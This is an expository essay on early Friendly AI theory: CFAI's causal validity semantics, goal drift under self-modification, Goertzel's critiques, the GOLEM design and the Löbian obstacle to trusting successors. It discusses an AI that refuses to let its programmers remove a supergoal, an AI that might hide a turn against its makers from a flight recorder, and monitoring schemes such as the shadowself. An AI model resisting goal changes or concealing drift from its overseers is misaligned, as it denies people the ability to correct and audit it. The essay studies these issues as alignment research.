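Yudkowsky expected that looking for the causes of a programmer's opinions would lead the AI towards what people have in common, rather than deeper into her own peculiarities, because people evolved to persuade one another. Suppose John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe. She will take this as a suggestion to look out for Sally Smith. To win her support, he must either appeal to her interests or argue as though his claim were true no matter who made it. Usually only the second method works on a mixed audience. So when someone keeps asking a person "Why?", her answers tend to move towards reasons that anybody could accept.

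People often decide first and invent reasons afterwards. Yudkowsky thought this had let evolution give them public-spirited justifications without making their behaviour public-spirited. If they followed their justifications without rationalising, he thought they would be total altruists "ninety-nine point nine percent of the time". An AI has no inherited tendency to rationalise, so it could take the justifications at face value. He predicted that if two people each taught such an AI, the AIs' philosophies would differ much less than their teachers' did.

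This plausibly explains why people argue in similar terms, but it is weaker evidence that they would reach the same conclusions. Followers of rival religions, for example, can all argue as though their claims were objectively true. Correcting the facts settles the dispute about driving because both parties want the same thing, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much freedom to give up for equality.

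Yudkowsky had such a disagreement with his own earlier views. He had once wanted an AI that valued life, truth and joy, but he decided that people could legitimately disagree about these, and that somebody's wish to die should override the value he saw in their life. CFAI therefore assumes an AI that respects people's wishes above all. By June 2002 he was leaning slightly towards an AI that respected freedom but also had its own idea of the good. He considered choosing that idea by majority vote, but preferred letting the AI have a "typical" morality from a range of equally good ones. Neither method would be necessary if people's principles converged on a single answer.

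The day before, Anand had asked on SL4 for evidence that a morality could rest on characteristics that all people share. Yudkowsky later referred him to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who had explained why complex evolved adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. He added that CFAI argues only that some set of shared characteristics exists, without saying what is in it. Tooby and Cosmides's argument supports the idea that people have the same moral machinery, but people can use it differently.

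CFAI also answers moral relativists, who hold that no objective standard of morality exists and that Friendliness is therefore arbitrary. Yudkowsky argued that a relativist who makes this objection expects the audience to regard arbitrariness as a fault. He could then adopt the audience's standard and would only have to show that Friendliness isn't arbitrary. He accepted that this doesn't refute relativism, since there could be millions of consistent relativists who never try to convince anyone. The reply works on people who already dislike arbitrariness. An AI might not, so Yudkowsky wanted its programmers to give it a prejudice against arbitrary and circular reasoning from the start.

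### The "actual definition" of Friendliness

Late in the book, Yudkowsky gives what he calls the actual definition of Friendliness, which divides a human mind into three layers. Anand (2002) had trouble explaining the theory and asked him for examples in *QUES*. Yudkowsky gave the ones in the table.

| Layer | What it contains | Example | How the AI uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panhuman | Complex mental machinery that at least 99 per cent of people share | Sympathy, including the ability to imagine being someone else | As a foundation |
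| Gaussian | Traits that vary in strength, roughly along a bell curve | The intensity of the emotions that contribute to altruism | As a foundation, often with the strength turned up |
| Personality | An individual's beliefs, memories and tastes | Yudkowsky's fondness for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Only as evidence about the other layers |

Friendliness is the morality an AI would reach by basing its principles on the panhuman and gaussian layers, without drawing on the programmers' personalities. Yudkowsky calls this "programmer-independent normative altruism", the altruism of an ideal reasoner.

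The AI would overlay everyone's preferences to look for a common centre. Yudkowsky pictures a preference as a cloud in a space of possible events, thickest around the events that satisfy it best. If everyone's clouds for a shared trait overlap, the combined cloud has a clear centre. Selfish desires mostly cancel out because each person's cloud surrounds a different person, while altruistic desires build up. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser.

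He defends this as fair using the example of two children dividing a candy bar. The boy wants all of it and the girl wants to split it evenly. Giving him three-quarters, halfway between their proposals, would not be fair. Similarly, if 95 per cent of humanity favours equal shares and each of the other 5 per cent wants the whole solar system, the 5 per cent don't change the result. He doubts that anything in the personality layer will matter in the end, but says that if it does, a majority vote could settle it.

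The AI would start from what its programmers say. Yudkowsky explained to SL4 that most of what it found behind their statements would be peculiar to them, like complicated molecules, but that some of the "atoms" making up those molecules would be common to everyone. One atom might be the emotion that makes helping people feel good. The AI could imagine a programmer who had this emotion at typical or maximum strength and work out what she would conclude. If the real programmers recognised the result as more altruistic than their own philosophy, the AI might begin to think that altruism is what makes their statements moral. Until then, it would have been interested in altruism only because it helped explain the statements.

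In *Understanding CFAI*, a set of questions he wrote after finishing the book, Smigrodzki (2002) asked what would happen if the centre of the combined cloud fell where nobody's preference was strong. If half of humanity likes hot tea and the other half likes iced tea, the average is a lukewarm drink that nobody wants. An AI that aimed at such a centre would produce results everyone found distasteful. Yudkowsky asked in reply what Smigrodzki would do in that situation, and what he would want a Friendly AI to do. Yudkowsky thought the AI should use its other principles to deal with the problem. That is sensible if the problem affects only one preference, but the other principles come from the same overlay and could have the same defect.

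The overlay also doesn't remove every unpleasant trait. Most people like to see cheats suffer, and because this wish isn't centred on the person who has it, it could build up much as altruism does. To leave it out, the AI must already judge that revenge is a bad motive. CFAI allows for this, since shapers can count against one another and the AI strengthens only the traits that its shapers recognise as good. But the result then depends on the principles the AI starts with, which come from its programmers.

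Yudkowsky allowed some ambiguity in the AI's morality, but he asked that it converge at least as well as ordinary human intuitions, since probably 95 per cent of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly. It should also be at least as good as any morality a living person would come up with, even after being uploaded to a computer and improving themselves to superintelligence. Whatever any individual could gain or lose from the remaining ambiguity should be tiny compared with what everyone gained. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaced this definition in 2004.

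### Treating the design as a fallible attempt

Learning better principles won't help an AI whose architecture is wrong, for example if the whole idea of shapers turns out to be a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to be able to step outside its goals and see itself as a physical object with a history. In that history, stars and planets form, life evolves, and a few people grow up with certain philosophies and type a program. He warned readers not to linger on this view because it could upset them. Smigrodzki replied that he had thought of himself this way for 10 to 15 years with no ill effects.

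The AI then considers the programmers' plan. Yudkowsky compares this to the AI planning to type "friendly". After it types "f" and "r", something it hadn't planned for adds a "q". The AI may check whether "q" was the letter it wanted, or whether "frqendly" is somehow a better word. If it finds no specific reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and carries on. He calls the "q" an extraneous cause, meaning one that came between the intention and the result.

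An AI with causal validity semantics sees its own creation in the same way:

- A programmer may hit the wrong key.
- She may write a line of code with a bug in it.
- Radiation may flip a bit in the AI's memory.
- The code may run exactly as written, but the design may not behave as she had pictured it.

In each case, the AI should repair itself in the direction of what its makers were trying to build.

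Yudkowsky suggested starting the lessons with spelling. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects it to "Friendly" and explains that her finger slipped. To understand this, the AI has to represent what she meant to type separately from what she typed. Later lessons would trace mistakes further back, beginning with decisions the programmers based on plainly false beliefs about the physical world.

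Yudkowsky hoped the AI would eventually be able to correct the theory it was built on. He imagined a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a completely different philosophy that everyone could see was better. The programmers should then be able to tell the AI that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and it should rewrite itself accordingly. On SL4, he suggested running a copy of the AI on isolated hardware, pushing the copy until its Friendliness failed, and then teaching the AI whatever would have let it foresee the failure.

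Michael Wilson, an AI developer, credited CFAI with several strategies for reducing the damage from design flaws. But he pointed out on an AI mailing list that a system can repair a flawed theory of Friendliness only if it has an accurate description of what the theory was for. By September 2002, Yudkowsky was working on the possibility that this description was also flawed. He wanted the AI to hold a redundant definition of "correction" and use it to correct the definition itself.

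Redundancy protects well against independent errors. If a scribe miscopies a word in one manuscript, a reader can find the right word in the others. But if every manuscript descends from one that already had the error, they all contain it and the reader won't notice. Similarly, programmers who share a misunderstanding of Friendliness are likely to build it into all the AI's overlapping definitions, including the definition of a mistake.

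### The rule of derivative validity

Causal validity semantics also had to handle an AI that distrusted its programmers so broadly that nothing they said could remove the distrust. In the most dangerous case, the AI would suspect that they were so wrong about its purpose that it would do better to find its own.

To deal with this, Yudkowsky proposed the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The AI would apply it roughly as follows.

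1. It suspects that human moral thinking is worthless.
2. Its own goals came from human moral thinking, and so did its standards for judging that thinking.
3. If the source is worthless, the rule makes those goals and standards worthless too.
4. Any new purpose that the AI invents will come from the same discredited mind or from an accident, so it has no better claim than the old one.

The suspicion therefore casts doubt on the whole AI and leaves it with no reason to prefer a new purpose. If a flipped bit gave it a different supergoal, it would regard the change as an accident. The new goal could take over only if the AI accepted the accident as valid, and Yudkowsky thought that an AI with no tendency to rationalise would have no motive to do so. If it lost all its goals, he hoped it would shut down in an orderly way, because the programmers would have arranged this in advance.

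The second step is true of an AI that people have built and taught. Yudkowsky accepted an exception to the fourth. If an objective morality exists, meaning moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, an AI might discover a purpose that came from neither humans nor an accident. In November 2000, Yudkowsky admitted that he had once been cavalier about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective. In CFAI he treats objective morality as one possibility among others, and wants the AI to cope equally well whether or not it exists.

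The third step is harder to accept, because effects often seem better than their causes. A pupil can become a better mathematician than her teacher, and a bad person can build an accurate calculator. CFAI itself aims for an AI that does the right thing even if all its programmers are wrong. Yudkowsky addresses this by making the AI's target the Friendly AI that a "normative human" would have created. But fallible programmers built the AI, and it has to construct the ideal of a normative human from what they gave it. The AI's moral improvement comes from that reasoning, and the rule doesn't explain how the result could be more valid than the programmers.

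### Where the chain of causes stops

Yudkowsky called the rule "fundamentally flawed" in the same passage that introduced it. If every valid goal needs a valid cause, that cause needs a valid cause too, and so on without end. But at some point after the Big Bang there were no valid causes, and today there are people with valid goals, so an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. He considered whether evolved minds might be valid because they match some timeless pattern, but then something would have to make the pattern valid.

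He wrote that people would really like "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", an argument that would make any intelligence Friendly, even one that began with no goals. He didn't have such an argument, and said that without one Friendliness was unstable in this ultimate sense.

His solution was to apply the rule to itself. Followed completely, the rule eliminates every desire, including any desire to follow it. He concluded that the AI should make an exception somewhere, depending on what it learns about objective morality.

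| What the AI learns about objective morality | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| It exists, and the AI knows what it is | The rule is satisfied and needs no exception |
| It may exist, but nobody has found it yet | The AI acts much as it would have anyway until someone does |
| It is impossible | The AI must accept that an invalid cause once had a valid effect, or use the rule only to correct definite errors |

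He admitted to being "still slightly shaky" on the last case.

CFAI offers "renormalization" in place of an ultimate foundation. The AI uses its principles as a whole to judge each separate principle and the history that produced it. This is circular, but Yudkowsky distinguished it from a principle that justifies itself. If somebody slipped an arbitrary rule into the AI, it would have many other principles with which to expose that rule. He added that human philosophers correct themselves in the same way and haven't yet found anything better.

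Smigrodzki tried following the chain of causes back. He thought it led to selfish organisms that became altruistic because altruism helped them survive, which would make their selfish goals the true foundation. He also thought a person could use the rule of derivative validity up to a point and still have a goal system that rested on itself. Yudkowsky replied that, without an objective morality, he would have to make a "controlled exception" somewhere around the evolution of altruism. The exact place would depend on whether evolution had acted as a puppeteer, as when someone feels entitled to something, or as a conduit that only provided the means, as when someone does mathematics. He thought the rule was more like mathematics.

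The comparison with mathematics helps less with altruism. People can test their sense of number by counting sheep or building bridges, which gives them grounds for trusting what evolution gave them. They have no similar test for altruism. Anyone who groups it with mathematics has already decided that it is valid, so their existing morality determines where the rule stops. An AI with different principles might stop the chain somewhere else and still pass its own inspection. Yudkowsky again relies on the prejudice against arbitrary goals to prevent this, and the programmers must install that prejudice correctly.

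In his reply to Smigrodzki, he said that Friendliness should be at least as stable as any human's morality, which is a weaker requirement than a proof. He added that if people reluctantly kept flawed principles for lack of better ones, the AI should too. This standard is reasonable for an AI that already has something close to human morality, but it doesn't help an AI that lacks it.

### Intended and accidental causes

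The AI also has to decide which causes are extraneous. That is easy with "frqendly", because the word has a known spelling and nobody wanted the "q". Suppose instead that a programmer deliberately gives extra weight to her own country's interests, and the code works as she meant it to. Her loyalty comes from where she happened to grow up, so by CFAI's definition of Friendliness it belongs to her personality and the AI should discard it. But it is also part of what she intended, and the AI is trying to carry out her intention.

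The AI therefore can't identify the error from its causal history alone. It also needs the three-layer definition, or something like it, to decide which parts of that history count. If the definition is wrong, the AI will misjudge which causes were intended and which were accidental.

Yudkowsky thought the AI could keep moving its foundation further back in time, from the programmers' statements to their emotions, and perhaps even ask whether altruism itself had "evolved wrong". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that terms such as "valid" and "programmers' intentions" were not rigorously defined, and Yudkowsky conceded that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete".

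### Knowing what the makers intended, and caring about it

Hibbard also objected to a guideline that told designers to have the AI model the process that created it. He thought any adequate intelligence would model the world anyway, and that the guideline was making up for a poor theory of intelligence. He was right that a capable AI needs no special design to learn what its makers intended, since knowing this would at least help it predict what they would do next, whatever its goals were. Causal validity semantics has to give the AI a reason to act on that knowledge.

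The AI with the fixed goal of painting cars green might understand that its makers chose green only because green cars were selling, and that they would have chosen red if they had known what was coming. It would use this knowledge to predict that they will try to change its paint. An AI with causal validity semantics could have the same beliefs about its makers, but it would treat "green" as a poor expression of what they wanted and start painting cars red.

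Yudkowsky wrote that the causal link between humans and an AI was not an argument that could make an arbitrary intelligence adopt a human purpose. People are in a similar position with evolution. In his reply to Smigrodzki, Yudkowsky cited Tooby and Cosmides's view that organisms carry out their adaptations and don't aim at reproductive fitness itself. Someone can learn that parental love evolved because it helped spread genes without feeling any obligation to have more children. The parallel is imperfect because evolution never intended anything, but it shows that a mind can understand where its goals came from and keep pursuing them as they are.

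The programmers must therefore make the AI care about their intentions early. An AI that began with only external reference semantics, and thought the programmers had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, might behave well because it had no other guidance, yet never become more confident in them. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a superintelligence that runs the solar system, thinks the programmers have a 1 per cent chance of being right, and "has absolutely nothing else to do". He advised installing causal validity semantics before the AI could modify itself.

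On SL4, Schoon defended this part of the design against Hibbard, arguing that an AI that understood why it had its values could reconstruct them if "value hackers" corrupted them, whereas one with values "carved in stone" could not. This works if the corrupted AI still wants its old values back. If the hackers, or a mistake by the programmers, removed that wish too, the AI could still explain where its old values came from but would have no reason to restore them.

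## Whether Friendliness would survive self-modification

An AI could also lose its values by accident. Each time a seed AI rewrites part of itself, it may change its goals slightly, and after enough rewrites it may be pursuing something else. Goertzel (2008) called this "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He had already described the problem on SL4 in March 2002, less than nine months after the release of CFAI.

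### Goertzel's objection

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to write about the goals of Novamente, the general AI Goertzel was building. Goertzel found them hard to explain apart from the rest of the system. On 8 March 2002 he posted an unpolished passage he had just typed for a book about Novamente.

Novamente represented its knowledge as a network of nodes and links, and each goal was a node. The MaximizeFriendliness node was very close to Yudkowsky's supergoal, but the design did not permanently rank any goal above the others. Goertzel thought programmers could get much the same effect by adjusting the settings to constantly feed activation to the Friendliness node and encourage the system to form links that treat its other goals as special cases of Friendliness. He expected that Novamente would then pursue Friendliness strongly and build an approximation of CFAI's hierarchy.

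Goertzel doubted that an AI would stay Friendly as it repeatedly rewrote itself. The AI might rewrite itself in order to stay Friendly but make a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. He thought such a mistake was almost inevitable sooner or later. The next rewrite would then aim at a slightly wrong idea of Friendliness, even if the AI carried it out perfectly. Later mistakes would add to the earlier ones, although the AI would never decide to give up Friendliness.

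Losses could add up over repeated rewrites if each one preserved only a fixed share of the AI's understanding of Friendliness and nothing restored the rest.

| Share preserved by each rewrite | Left after 100 rewrites | Left after 1,000 | Left after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Making an AI a hundred times more accurate lets it make about a hundred times as many rewrites before it loses the same amount of Friendliness. But if the AI gets more accurate with each rewrite, so that the first loses 1 per cent and each later one loses half as much as the one before, it keeps about 98 per cent of its Friendliness however many rewrites it makes.

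In describing his disagreement with Yudkowsky, Goertzel took him to believe that an AI able to modify itself in sophisticated ways would already make too few reasoning errors for its idea of Friendliness to degenerate. Goertzel's own intuition was "not so clear on this point".

He also argued that the AI's idea of Friendliness could change without any error. In Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to a huge number of other nodes and links. Suppose the Friendliness node is linked to the AI's concepts of a person, of harm and of consent. If the AI reorganises its concept of a person so that it no longer covers people in a coma, the Friendliness node will look the same, but the AI will protect fewer people. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues later treated "representation drift" and "motivation drift" as separate sources of goal change.

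Goertzel considered giving the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very difficult to achieve, because the AI would have to preserve the meaning of everything connected to the concept while rewriting much of it. A superhuman AI might discover how to do this, but perhaps only after its idea of Friendliness had drifted from its programmers'.

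Goertzel's tentative solution was for the AI to stay in continual contact with people. People tend to keep the same definitions as those they often talk to, which is a large part of what holds a culture together. An advanced Novamente living in a community of Friendly humans would therefore be more likely to keep a human-like notion of Friendliness. In terms of the table, contact would restore some of the loss between rewrites. Goertzel admitted that this was not demonstrably a complete solution, and his own earlier prediction counts against it. In January 2001 he had told Yudkowsky that AIs would probably find one another more interesting than they found humans, much as humans find one another more interesting than other animals. If so, the contact would fade just as the rewrites became more drastic.

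### What CFAI offers against drift

CFAI argues that a Friendly AI won't want to make itself unFriendly, because it judges every change by its present goals. That works when the AI foresees a change's effects. Goertzel was asking about effects it doesn't foresee, and for those CFAI relies on the AI's ability to inspect and repair itself.

Yudkowsky reasoned that a feature of the AI's design will last through many rewrites only if the AI's picture of itself includes the feature and a reason for having it. Otherwise the AI may delete the feature as useless code or damage it while improving something else. At first the reason might be just "the programmers say this is a good idea", which the AI or the programmers would expand later.

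If a rewrite accidentally deletes a safeguard, the AI can then rebuild it, as it would rebuild the log of its thoughts. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to be as resilient as subgoals, but he did not want to freeze their content, because that would stop the AI from growing wiser.

Yudkowsky was especially careful about changes to the goal system itself, which he thought the AI should make only after looking far ahead. Eurisko shows what can happen without foresight. During one experiment, it produced a heuristic stating that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first it eliminated.

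CFAI also describes ways to test the AI and detect when it has gone wrong. In a wisdom tournament, the AI works out how it would have behaved with some of its knowledge missing, with false moral information, or even with an instinct to kill. If the weakened version would have failed, the AI looks for a general improvement that would have prevented the failure, rather than a patch that contains the answer. Yudkowsky saw that running a hostile version of the AI would be dangerous even inside a sealed program. His best idea was a "shadowself", whose every thought the real AI could see and stop. This setup would have two layers of protection, and if the weaker layer ever failed, the AI should perhaps give up such tournaments permanently.

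A "flight recorder" would let investigators examine the AI's past. If the hardware is fully deterministic and a tamper-proof record contains every input with its exact timing, they can reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. An AI that turned against its makers might hide the change within a second, but investigators could always replay that second, so the AI would have to hide the change from every analysis tool that people might invent later. The recorder works best if it runs from the first moments of the first version. It is most useful against an AI that at some point forms the intention to deceive. An AI whose idea of Friendliness drifts never forms such an intention, so investigators would have to compare what its concepts meant at different times.

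These safeguards protect best against damage to one part of a mind whose other parts are sound. Goertzel's first argument is harder to answer because the error affects the AI's ability to judge Friendliness, which it also uses to inspect its next version. Yudkowsky expected disagreements about objective matters to shrink as intelligence increased. If an AI thinks the sky is sea-green and its programmers think it is turquoise, better information will bring both closer to the actual colour. This helps with drift only if the AI can keep observing Friendliness, and much of its evidence about Friendliness consists of what people say and the concepts it uses to interpret their words.

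A remark in CFAI about communities of AIs suggests a more direct defence. Yudkowsky asks why such communities wouldn't keep versions of the original AI, with its original goal system, to spot developing problems. Comparing each new version with the original prevents small errors from going unnoticed just because each version resembles the last. But the original will be much less intelligent than its distant descendants, so it may not understand what it is supposed to approve. It would also object to real moral progress unless it could follow the reasons for it.

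### Arguments about drift on SL4

Goertzel and Yudkowsky had begun this argument in January 2001, over evolution. Goertzel expected AIs to learn by making imperfect copies of themselves. An AI unsure whether a change would make it smarter could try it on a copy first. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection, the starting point had made little difference. The populations ended up in the states reachable from the widest range of starting points. If indifference to humans was such a state, AIs would drift into it even if the first ones were Friendly. He imagined AIs busy with their own affairs for which Friendliness was "number 5,347 on their priority list".

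Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI might have no reason to copy itself, and that if it did copy itself, it would have every reason to keep the copies Friendly. In CFAI he agreed that blind evolution and Friendliness are opposed. If programmers breed AIs by mutating them at random and keeping the best chess players, the AIs' original goals will collapse into winning at chess, since nothing else affects which of them survive. But he thought a community of Friendly AIs could screen its own offspring. A quick check, using a tenth of the available computing power, should catch every harmful mutation by itself. A full check would follow, and if it ever found something the quick check had missed, the community should abandon the method. He still considered evolution unsafe and advised against using it.

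In May 2002, Goertzel compared predicting the stability of goals with predicting the weather. He wrote that heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until people learned of Edward Lorenz's work on chaos. Yudkowsky objected to treating a Friendly AI as a complex nonlinear system, because it is a mind that makes choices. He argued that anyone who sees a mind's self-improvement as random drift will overlook the forces that make it more than that. He was right that an AI that notices and cares about its errors differs from a storm, but it can still be unstable, and he gave no estimate of how much the AI's choices would correct its goals compared with how much its mistakes would change them.

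That month Goertzel also proposed a different set of values in an essay on AI morality. Goertzel (2002) believed that complex minds naturally arrange themselves with abstract concepts at the top and concrete ones below. He considered being good to humans a fairly concrete value, so he thought a mind with Friendliness at the top would probably reorganise itself and, in doing so, overturn its values. He considered this extremely likely and thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly unlikely, but wrote that nobody had the theory needed to calculate the probability.

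Goertzel wanted to build in "Easy" values, which a program could recognise mathematically, such as creating new patterns and preserving useful old ones. The Novamente system had a PleasureNode whose satisfaction rose when it did these things. Valuing life and the happiness of others was "Hard", because a young AI would have no concept of life or happiness. Teachers would instil these values by raising the node's pleasure when the system was around happy people. Goertzel thought the Easy values were more likely to survive, but that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival".

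Even if Goertzel was right about which values last, the more durable ones benefit people less. An AI could create endless new patterns in a universe without humans. Goertzel himself warned that a system might become superhumanly intelligent, perhaps absorbed in mathematics and astronomy, without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, replied that Goertzel had confused two kinds of hierarchy. Buying a ticket serves the goal of travelling but isn't a kind of travelling, so the goal at the top of a chain need not be the most abstract concept. He thought goals usually involve concepts at a middle level of abstraction, which are the easiest to picture and act on. He also thought even a very abstract idea of Friendliness could stay stable if it remained tied to concrete examples and the AI kept receiving feedback, which might be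 as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button. The reply answers the point about hierarchy well, but its case for stability relies on people continuing to correct the AI, as Goertzel's own remedy did.

Others, including Yudkowsky, expected an AI's goals to be too stable. In February 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that without external reference semantics he feared goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when they were stupid or wrong. In January, *Stablity of SIs* (Clements, 2002) had quoted a message from Wei Dai, who thought superintelligences would quickly settle on long-term goals. He argued that human societies change partly because people die and others replace them, and partly because people adopt ideas that turn out not to work. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't have these problems.

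In December, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a simple reinforcement learner would freeze its own goals. Hibbard replied that Goertzel had raised "exactly the opposite objection". He conceded that nobody could prove that an AI's concern for human happiness wouldn't drift, but suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain so that she no longer loved her children. Hardly any would, but an AI could refuse every change it recognised as a threat to its goals and still drift through changes it thought harmless.

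### From an abstract invariant to a fixed evaluator

By 2004, Yudkowsky had a stricter idea of how to prevent drift. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the first task of Friendly AI as maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". The invariant, or property that stays the same, would be the outcome the AI aims at, even if any or all of its code were replaced. Yudkowsky called this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought it was much harder to find an invariant that wouldn't lead the AI to wipe out the human species.

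His optimism makes sense if the AI makes only changes that it can prove will preserve the target. Each rewrite would then have a fidelity of practically 100 per cent, so small losses would not add up. The same document lists probabilistic self-modification with no fixed target, such as directed evolution, among the easier ways to destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky later explained to Goertzel that such a proof would cover only the AI's own reasoning, inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. It would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property, including the requirement to preserve it, as it modifies itself. Goertzel objected that an AI could satisfy this and still do harm. His extreme example was that aliens might destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000.

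In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that goal preservation would be a basic drive of intelligent systems. CFAI's AI with three supergoals reasoned the same way when it refused to let its programmers remove one, because its future self would no longer pursue it. This reasoning explains why an AI would try to prevent its goals from drifting but doesn't show that it would succeed. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik thinks that agents that care about consequences have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but that doing so seems very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones. Even a civilisation that eventually stabilised its goals might first drift far from the values of people today.

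In a 2008 paper, Goertzel considered giving an AI an extra top-level goal of keeping its other goals. He described the mathematics as "semi-rigorous at best". He took it to suggest that an AI might plausibly preserve some goals that people care about, but he left open how serious drift would be in practice.

A reader of his blog, Nick Tarleton, thought the extra goal would do harm. He argued that an AI that aims to be helpful already has a reason to stay helpful, and that anything it trades off against helpfulness will make it less helpful. If its designers can foresee situations that might tempt it to abandon its aims, the AI can foresee them too and be wary. Tarleton also asked why an AI should keep a goal in the unusual case where it could better achieve that goal by giving it up. His criticism works for an AI that judges its own changes well, and he made an exception for one that is less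 intelligent than a human or badly biased. It is harder to fit either category to the case that had worried Goertzel in 2002, in which the AI's judgement gradually gets worse.

Two years later, Goertzel tried keeping the judge separate from the system that changes. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010) and the posts leading up to it, he called an AI "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period. A Chinese friend had told him that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent, who would watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. His design, GOLEM, works roughly like this:

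1. A search program looks for better programs to run the AI.
2. A prediction program estimates what the world would be like if the AI used each of them.
3. A goal evaluator, the "parent", scores those possible worlds.
4. A fixed controlling program installs the candidate with the highest expected score.

The AI can replace its search and prediction programs with better ones. A fixed test checks each new prediction program against records of the past. The goal evaluator also scores possible futures on whether they preserve this arrangement, so the AI has a reason to keep it. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the system steadfast as long as the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He started a proof but didn't finish it, and *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offers an "informal but careful" argument instead.

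GOLEM uses protected code, as Lenat's Eurisko did, a measure that CFAI accepts only for a young AI. Mike Tintner, a participant in an email list on the Singularity, complained that an AI wouldn't be generally intelligent if it couldn't change its goals as radically as a person who converts from religion to atheism. Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only aim is to do what a god on a mountain wants. If the god tells him to do science, make art and cure suffering, the man can be enormously creative in its service.

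Goertzel saw that the design mostly moves the difficulty into the evaluator. Scoring the futures open to a superintelligence takes great intelligence, so the evaluator will need improving. If a second AI improves it, that AI needs its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", and the series has to end somewhere. Abram Demski, who discussed the design with him, suggested that the AI could learn to reproduce the evaluator's scores in less time, without changing the standard. But a fixed standard becomes outdated as the world changes. Goertzel concluded that the really hard problem was to update the goals while preserving their spirit. He considered basing the evaluator on humanity's combined and changing views, but he expected superhuman AIs to change what people want, so even this system wouldn't stay true to the original human goals forever.

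### The Löbian obstacle

The problem Yudkowsky had considered straightforward turned out to have a central difficulty. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs, which approve others in turn, like repeating tiles. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two MIRI workshops, found that the most natural way to set up such an AI leaves it unable to trust its successor.

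Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. It does its proofs in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic. It now wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. It has to reason about them in general:

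1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So for any action it takes, T proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the AI needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe."
4. The AI relies only on what it can prove in T, so T must prove this principle about itself.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, shows that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P.

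The argument fails at its last step. The system T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1". A consistent system therefore can't prove the general principle the AI needs.

This is the Löbian obstacle, and it prevents the AI from approving even a perfectly safe successor or an exact copy of itself. For the same reason, the AI can't trust its own future decisions on the grounds that it will have proved them safe. Goertzel's problem is different, because his AI approves successors that it ought to reject.

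One way around the obstacle is for each AI to use a slightly weaker system than its maker did. T₁ is a starting system, T₀, plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI using T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₉₉ is trustworthy, and that successor can approve one using T₉₈. But the AI that uses T₀ can't approve a successor, and each generation can prove less than the one before, even though each is supposed to be an improvement.

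Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a subtler method, in which the rules contain a countdown *k* with no specified value. When one generation proves a statement about *k*, the next may rely on the same statement about *k* − 1. Both generations use the same rules, so the system no longer gets visibly weaker. But the guarantee still shrinks by one step each time, and an ideal reasoner shouldn't need an arbitrary number to trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

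A designer might instead let the AI approve any successor that follows the same proof rule, without requiring a proof that the rule leads to safe actions. This avoids Löb's theorem, but it ties every future AI to the original logic, even if one of them discovers a better logic. The AI would also judge a successor by the procedure it follows instead of by what it will do.

Giving an AI too much trust in its successors creates a different problem. Suppose its goal is for somebody to press a button at least once, and it may leave this to its successors if it can prove that one of them will do it. It reasons that it can safely wait, because the next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Every version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

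Löb's theorem applies to proof, and real AIs mostly deal in probabilities. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem doesn't arise for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that an AI reasoning this way would keep its design. The paper sketches the missing results. In its terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't modify that self given the chance.

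Demski and colleagues study agents that do whatever they would have wanted to commit themselves to in advance. The first kind chooses a complete plan covering every situation it might face. The researchers assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how its program works. Any plan that includes self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

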